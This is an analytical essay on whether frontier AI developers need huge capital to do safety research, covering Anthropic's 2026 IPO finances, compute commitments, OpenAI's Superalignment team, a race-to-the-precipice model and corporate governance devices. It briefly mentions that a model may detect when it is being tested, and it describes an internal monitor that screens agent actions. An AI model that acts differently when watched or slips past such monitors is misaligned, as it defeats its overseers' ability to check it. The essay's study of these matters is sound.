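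Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. An earlier draft called a continuous series of overlapping model releases necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core plan to be using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic said in 2023 that it needed frontier models to study their dangers, and by 2026 it also needed them for revenue.

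### Which safety work needs a frontier model

Anthropic's best argument in 2023 was that some dangers may appear only when AI systems become capable enough to understand their own situation or deceive people. It compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. A method that lets people supervise a weak model may therefore fail on a strong one.

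There is now more reason to believe this argument. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that a model may detect when someone is testing it, and that unexpected abilities may emerge during training and go unnoticed until after release.

Some safety work exists only inside a frontier developer, because a university with a small model has no comparable deployment to study. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitor screened every action before an agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in a month, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that a second system reviewed finished work and sent about 50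 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

Other kinds of safety work need much less.

| Safety work | What it requires | Can outsiders do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the newest models for dangerous abilities | The model itself, before release | Yes, if the developer gives them access |
| Overseeing agents inside a developer | The developer's systems and records | Partly, as embedded evaluators |
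| Changing how a developer trains its newest model | The model's weights and a lot of computing | Only if the developer adopts their methods |
| Much interpretability research | The weights of a reasonably good model | Yes, though someone must check the results on stronger models |
| Theory, and reviewing developers' safety claims | Little or no computing | Yes |

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is the most disputed case. Anthropic called it a "big, risky bet" in 2023, and the successes it listed then came from vision models and small language models. A method that works only on small models would have little use, but researchers can do the early work on such models cheaply.

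Researchers can sometimes imitate a future problem with models they already have. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes an experiment in which a team at OpenAI got a weaker model to control a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with AI smarter than they are. The experiment needs one model to be more capable than the other, so it can be done with two old models. But a lack of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas, so the experiment only partly counts against the argument that safety work depends on raising capital.

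Reviewing a developer's reasoning is cheaper still. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit METR objected to the survey's sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR needed the report and good judgment to do this, but not a model of its own. Even Anthropic says that safety research usually requires less computing than frontier training, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

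The case for owning a frontier model also depends on how far behind the downloadable ones are. If Mozilla's estimate of about four months is right, anyone can soon study the internals of a model close to the best and retrain it, which even paying customers of a closed model can't do. A researcher working on a general method for detecting deception can tolerate that delay, but it is too long for someone who has to decide whether to release a model next week. A lot can also change in a few months. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

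### What the frontier costs

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in May 2021. In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, it raised another $580 million, partly to build infrastructure for studying more powerful models. In May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), it raised $65 billion in a single round, more than 500 times the amount raised in the first.

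The table combines figures from Mowshowitz with those in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total raised | About $141 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June 2026 | $131.7 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |
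| Computing and infrastructure costs, January to June 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss, January to June 2026 | $693 million |

Two other figures in the press are consistent with these, though they may not look it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose mainly because the company had become more valuable. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Anthropic's "annualized revenue" was $65 billion in July. That figure is a month's sales scaled up to a year, and it fits the $16.8 billion the company took in over the quarter.

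Press totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing range from $417 billion to $807 billion, mostly because they count different things. The Hindustan Times' $417 billion covers commitments made since the end of 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Reuters found $518 billion of obligations in the draft prospectus. The contracts that Anthropic names in the public filing add up to about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The New York Times' $807 billion is an upper limit, because it includes agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic must pay about $269 billion of its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses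 the capacity.

Reaching the frontier cost investors much less than these totals suggest. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion and still had all but about $10 billion of it in June, so Mowshowitz concludes that it has spent very little. Staying at the frontier is more expensive. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

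So the second premise is true, but these sums aren't the cost of safety research. Much of the computing serves customers. The amount a developer needs also depends on what its rivals spend. When one developer raises more, even a safety-minded one, the others need more to keep up.

The commitments also make Anthropic dependent on rapid growth. To recoup its spending, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Amodei said early in 2026 that if a company in this position misjudged the timing of its growth by a year, it would go bankrupt.

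### How much of the money reaches safety work

Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, and it told investors that the returns were unclear. It also said that safety research and model development compete for the same computing, money and skilled researchers. People who make the capital argument tend to leave out this competition, since they treat a frontier model mainly as something safety researchers can use.

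The best figures available are for computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers one week in July. Safety work took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. It also points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. However, one week may not be typical, and Anthropic chose what to count.

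Even a small share of such a large budget is a lot of money. Anthropic hasn't said how much of its computing goes to research, but if research took half of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, 6% of that half would be about $270 million, before salaries. That is more than twice what Britain's AISI and the US center together get for a whole year.

Philanthropy is also small by comparison. The EA Crux Project wiki estimates that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, two of the largest donors in the field, have given about $336 million to AI safety since 2011, and that a fund associated with Tallinn distributed $34 million in 2025. The wiki's percentages don't quite add up, so these figures are rough, but only a very large error would change the comparison.

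OpenAI's experience is a reason not to assume that a company's money will reach its safety researchers. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the problem within four years.

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, although it was nowhere near the limit. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded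 the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders said publicly that they wanted to raise their safety work to match the stakes, with more emphasis on testing models under development.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing it pledged would have become a much smaller share of its total. The promise covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. After two years at that rate, the pledged amount would have been about 2% of the total. A pledge to spend a share of each year's computing would have grown with the company, and outsiders could have checked it if OpenAI had published the figures.

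More money may not help when a company is short of people or attention. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a set of ambitious security research projects from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources for another security goal that it thought would do more good. That may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic presumably wasn't short of cash for the projects, since it had raised $65 billion that month.

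### A billion dollars against fifty million

A simplified, invented example shows what the argument has to establish. A frontier developer has a budget of $20 billion and spends 5% of it, or $1 billion, on safety. A nonprofit spends its whole budget of $50 million on safety. The developer spends 20 times as much on safety as the nonprofit, but it also spends its remaining $19 billion on making models more capable.

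More capable models create new safety problems. Suppose every $1 billion of capability spending creates problems that would take $50 million of safety work to solve. The developer then does $1 billion of safety work but creates problems that would take $950 million to solve, so its net contribution to safety is $50 million, the same as the nonprofit's.

The result changes if rivals would have made some of the same progress anyway, because the developer is then responsible for fewer of the new problems.

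| Safety work needed for each $1 billion of capability spending | Developer's net contribution if none of the progress would have happened anyway | Net contribution if half of it would have |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $620 million | $810 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $525 million |
| $80 million | Minus $520 million | $240 million |

The nonprofit contributes $50 million in every case. Nobody knows which row or column is closest to the truth, and people who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about this. The developer's $1 billion will impress someone who thinks rivals would have built the same models a few months later, but not someone who thinks each new leader makes the others hurry.

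The example overstates the case for the developer by treating $1 billion of safety work as 20 times as useful as $50 million. If good safety researchers are scarce, the first $50 million will pay for the best projects and the last $50 million for much weaker ones. But the example also leaves out the developer's access to its own models. The nonprofit can't test an unreleased model or change how a company trains it unless the company agrees, however much the nonprofit spends.

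### Safety as a selling point

Supporters also argue the reverse, that safety helps a company earn and raise money. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models that they can understand and control. If supporters are right, safety and commercial goals conflict less than critics think.

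Customers will plausibly pay for some kinds of safety. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay for one that follows instructions and doesn't invent transactions. It has less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the bank's own risk is about the same as everyone else's. The market rewards reliability for the customer much more than protection for everyone else. Similarly, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

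Anthropic's sales don't settle whether customers value its caution. Nearly 12,000 organizations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, but they may be paying for quality. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) attributes the company's steady stream of business customers to an early decision to train its models for coding. When growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to customers disliking several models, concerns about data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI. These explanations have little to do with whether customers thought Anthropic was careful.

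A developer can also lose money by limiting how its models are used. Anthropic opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration then moved to restrict its government business. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favor in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. This position may have attracted other customers. It may also have attracted recruits, as Amodei says Anthropic's practices in general do. Nobody has published an estimate of whether any such gains exceeded the loss.

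A safety reputation probably helped with early investors. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has also given large sums to AI safety. Later investors such as Amazon and Google also sell computing to the company, so they have other reasons to invest. Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic plays down both the danger from AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably because it was writing for ordinary investors. Anthropic did still warn them of catastrophic risks.

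The incidents of July 2026 made a reputation for safety more valuable, at least for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, though neither wanted to slow down enough to lose customers to a more capable rival. The commercial incentive probably does little more than reward a company for being somewhat safer than its competitors, provided that its models are nearly as good.

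### Paying for safety work without owning the frontier

Government grants could pay for theoretical safety research, safety work on downloadable models and reviews of developers' claims, but grants and donations wouldn't cover the cost of building a frontier model. OpenAI raised $137 million in donations and stopped relying on them in 2019, when frontier models cost far less to build than they do now.

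A state could train its own frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic pointed out that training the most advanced systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Governments paid for both, so a public frontier laboratory would have been an ordinary large science project at the time. It is a much bigger undertaking now that one company spends $50 billion a year on computing, 5,000 times the US center's appropriation. A public laboratory would also face Anthropic's old trade-off, because it would have to advance the frontier to stay at it.

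Guaranteed access would be cheaper. A law could require every frontier developer to set aside 1% of its computing for approved outside researchers to use on its newest models. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, its share would be worth about $180 million a year. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of access, so Anthropic's share could support about 450 inquiries of that size a year, if there were enough qualified people to carry them out.

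Such a law would weaken the claim that safety-minded people have to run a frontier company to do this research. It wouldn't answer another claim in *Core Views*, that somebody also has to build an organization that can quickly put the latest safety research into real systems. An outsider might discover a better way to train a model, only for every developer to ignore it. Governments could require some methods once they were well established, but new ones would still depend on a developer willing to try them first. This is the strongest remaining part of the capital argument, and it supports having at least one careful developer at the frontier more than any particular amount of fundraising.

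The companies' success may also create a new source of grants. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit's stake in the company would exceed $100 billion. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $48 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If the nonprofit and the fund spent 1% of these holdings on safety each year, they would provide almost $1.5 billion, far more than governments and donors provide now. They may have other priorities, since OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit would work in health care, education and science. The money would also depend on the two companies' share prices, so safety researchers might reduce their own funding if they persuaded the world to slow AI down.

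## How investors and competition affect safety decisions

Investors who fund frontier models want a return, and delaying a model for safety also delays that return. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic took on many new investors by listing on the Nasdaq. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and three other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and similar rights. The company's own share of the public offering was about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not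 to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The banks that ran the sale could buy up to 147 million more shares, as Moran notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

### How capital creates pressure

Anthropic felt this pressure long before it listed. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway and later called the delay painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Amodei put safety first, but the delay was short. After almost a week the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

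Listing on a stock exchange increases the number of people who lose money immediately when the share price falls, including employees. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, and most existing holders can sell the rest within 180 days. An engineer who argues for holding back a model in that period may be supporting a decision that lowers the share price and leaves colleagues with less money, for example to buy a house.

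Long-term spending commitments also give a company a deadline for earning revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $68 billion a year, so without further growth the payments due that year would exceed its revenue.

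Suppose a new model would add $20 billion a year to sales. Delaying it by six weeks would cost the company about $2.3 billion in sales, and it would still owe about $8 billion for computing over that period. But a company with enough capital can afford to wait. Anthropic can do so easily because it had large cash reserves even before the listing. The same delay would be much harder for a company that had spent its reserves because its growth had fallen behind its commitments.

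Funders can gain control as well as a financial interest, but at Anthropic they have gained few votes. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but the company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. They still have influence because Anthropic depends on them for computing and can't quickly replace them.

Investor pressure does not necessarily explain every retreat from a safety commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the same month in which it raised $30 billion. The timing suggests that investors may have played a part, but Anthropic itself cited its rivals, which a company with no investors would also have had.

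### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each chooses how careful to be.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a team gains a lot of ground by being careless.
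- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precautions, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

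Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and then an 80% chance that its AI works, so its chance of success is 40%. If only one team cuts its level to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its chance of success to about 41.7% (0.595 × 0.7). Each team therefore has a reason to cut its safety level.

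Both teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, because a team that went on to 0.4 would lower its chance of success from 25% to 23.8%. At 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's chance of success is half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

The general result comes from the same trade-off. A small cut of size d in a team's safety level raises its chance of winning by d ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it d ÷ n. The gain and the cost are equal when

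s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or when s is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
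| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages come from made-up inputs, so they are useful for their pattern, not as forecasts. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every row, and reducing enmity makes it less likely.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes teams less safe, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so with e at 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a level of 0.4 and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. This case is probably the closest match to frontier AI, where companies publish their test scores. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

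Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than carelessness, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

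### What the model leaves out

The model describes which team wins and how careful it is, but not when it wins, so it can't show that an extra team makes AI arrive sooner. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI models and can learn from each other's accidents. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, in which careless developers save money and move faster, and the length of the race can matter.

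The model also has no regulator. Commenters on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, pointed this out, and one added that an AI may need to be somewhat safe to work at all. If so, teams would cut safety less than the equations imply. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. A company that expected to suffer most from its own accident would be more careful.

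*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a competition in which the winner gains a big advantage and everyone shares any catastrophe. In this model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. This may be because a player who waits is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

Investors are also missing from the model, and they could increase or reduce the danger. Someone who owns shares in only one developer loses when a rival succeeds, which is like high enmity (e) in the model. An investor with money in several developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Anthropic, should care less about which one wins. In the model, lower enmity means less danger. This might be a reason to welcome such investors, though they would also have a reason to help those developers avoid competition that benefits customers.

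### Whether a careful newcomer makes the race worse

Critics of safety-minded developers argue that each new competitor, however good its intentions, gives the others a reason to hurry. In the race model, adding a third team like the first two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Amodei partly agrees with the critics, accepting that being ahead speeds up the field. WPXI reports METR's estimate that by autumn 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

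But that third team cuts its safety whenever it benefits from doing so, and a safety-minded company is supposed not to. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include such a company, but it is easy to add one to their equations. In this version, µ and e stay at 1 for the two original teams, which know how the newcomer behaves but not anyone's exact capability. A strong newcomer has a capability between 1 and 2, while the original teams' capabilities are between 0 and 1.

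| Who joins the two original teams | Original teams' safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 50% |
| A similar team | 0.33 | 67% |
| A team of similar capability that never cuts safety | 0.48 | 50% |
| A much stronger team that never cuts safety | 0.27 | 29% |
| A much stronger team that cuts safety when it pays | 0.24 | 33% |

The strong, careful newcomer makes its rivals much more reckless, as the critics say, but it still lowers the overall danger because it usually wins. A careful newcomer with no lead does almost no harm, but it also does almost no good because it wins less than 4% of the time.

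In the last row, a strong team that cares only about itself reduces the danger nearly as much as one that never compromises, because a team far ahead has little need to gamble. This weakens the case for giving a company credit for its principles. Principles matter more in a close race, where the newcomer adds 17 percentage points of danger without them and none with them. Frontier AI looks more like a close race. The calculation leaves out the main way Anthropic hopes to help, by getting rivals to copy its safeguards, and the main way critics say it does harm, by leaving everyone less time.

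Supporters answer the point about time by saying that others would have built the same systems anyway. The small gaps between companies partly support this. If a leader that is three months ahead closed tomorrow, the second company would reach the same stage about three months later. But this assumes that the rivals' present speed doesn't depend on the leader. Over several years, the leader may have shown investors that AI sells and prompted its rivals to raise more money. Without it, they might now be a year further back. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so confidence on either side is hard to justify.

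The reply is also no argument against a rule that would slow every developer, though it may excuse one company for carrying on while the others do. Each of five developers could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, even if the withdrawal of all five would change a great deal. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about countries, the case for a race rests partly on the belief that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A developer that acts on the same belief gives its rivals more evidence for it.

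Amodei objects to a general halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which by his argument limits how long a slowdown could last unless China joined it. He denies that the Race to the Top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes the idea fairly, but a company that has to stay near the front to have influence will often have to hurry.

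### Legal devices that hold investors back

In the race model, a careful newcomer helps only because it stays careful no matter what. Real companies have tried to come closer to that guarantee by adopting unusual legal structures.

| Device | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit | Doesn't fix how much weight safety gets |
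| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Can't run the company or dismiss its chief executive directly |
| Anthropic founders' special share | Gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters | Doesn't elect the trust's four directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Can't make staff or investors stay |

Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, warned investors that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that a delay surprised them. But the duty to balance that purpose against profit is loose. Directors could also claim to have met it if they released a model early because they thought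 the revenue would do more good.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose directors who will take that duty seriously. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist hold four of the five seats, and the fifth is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

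Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If the trustees objected to a release, they could advise against it or replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. These replacements would probably take longer than the release.

Under the rules described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time. This power to amend was meant to protect investors from the trustees. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz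 concluded from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft created a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many shares Anthropic sells. A company belonging to seven co-founders holds that share, so any four of them can decide how to vote it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders, so those shareholders have the most influence when the founders are divided.

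The special share protects Anthropic from a hostile takeover or a shareholder revolt, but not from its founders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. The voting structure doesn't remove the temptation to put that money ahead of safety, though the founders may resist it.

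The arrangement could also outlast the people it depends on. The founders' share loses its privilege after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, but Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company would not buy it back for another 450 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. Outsiders would therefore need several years to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would keep its majority.

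In October 2025, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. On paper this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's trust, because one mission-driven body chooses the whole board. But the foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so its charitable budget depends on OpenAI's share price. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation.

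### OpenAI's board in 2023

The best-known test of such a structure came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman and said it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff then put pressure on the board, with a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

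The directors lost their seats, and the nonprofit lost much of its credibility as a check on the company. Investors could have lost huge sums, but the quick reversal prevented most of those losses. The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can give a board little power if staff and funders can take the company's value elsewhere. The board never publicly named a specific danger or asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so the episode doesn't show that investors defeated a safety measure.

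Investors and customers asked Anthropic that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. This presumably reassured the investors, but the trust is meant to be a safeguard against them. If it could never remove a popular chief executive over investors' objections, it might fail when it was most needed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

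In 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the US government, for refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that a district court sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory. A divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

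Anthropic lost federal business and paid legal fees because of its refusal, and it told investors that the dispute might significantly harm its reputation however the case ended. It hasn't published the total cost. Investors still backed the company, and its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, during the dispute.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue and endure the government's anger to keep a limit it has announced. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic would act in the race to build more capable models. Refusing one use of a finished model doesn't require a company to build the next one more slowly, and a rival that accepts the Pentagon's contract gains a customer but not a technical lead. Investors could therefore tolerate the refusal without giving up the technical progress they were mainly paying for.

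### The delay of November 2026

Delaying a new model puts a developer's lead at risk. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. CNN reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, published by Scripps News, that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

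Amodei called such delays costly. Nobody outside the company can estimate the cost of this one, because the lost sales would come later and depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would equal half of it.

Shareholders didn't seem to mind, as the price rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. Investors may have liked the caution, thought that a company willing to wait must be confident about its lead, or reacted to something else. One day's price can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the theory that markets punish every safety delay. However, anyone who had bought at the opening price of $111.50 was still losing money.

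The announcement also went further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded much firmer, promising to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to "bend to either business or political pressure." Lawyers write a prospectus partly to avoid promising too much, so the two positions may be closer than they sound. A short, voluntary delay at one company is also a much smaller step than pacing the whole industry.

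The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down soon after selling shares to the public. But the company had just raised a record sum, its founders controlled the general vote and investors knew about its mission, so the delay can't show what it would do without those advantages. The delay also doesn't prove that Anthropic's legal structure made the difference, because OpenAI, which has a different structure, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

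Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work hasn't made enough progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, especially if a rival had released a better model by then and Anthropic's share price had fallen.
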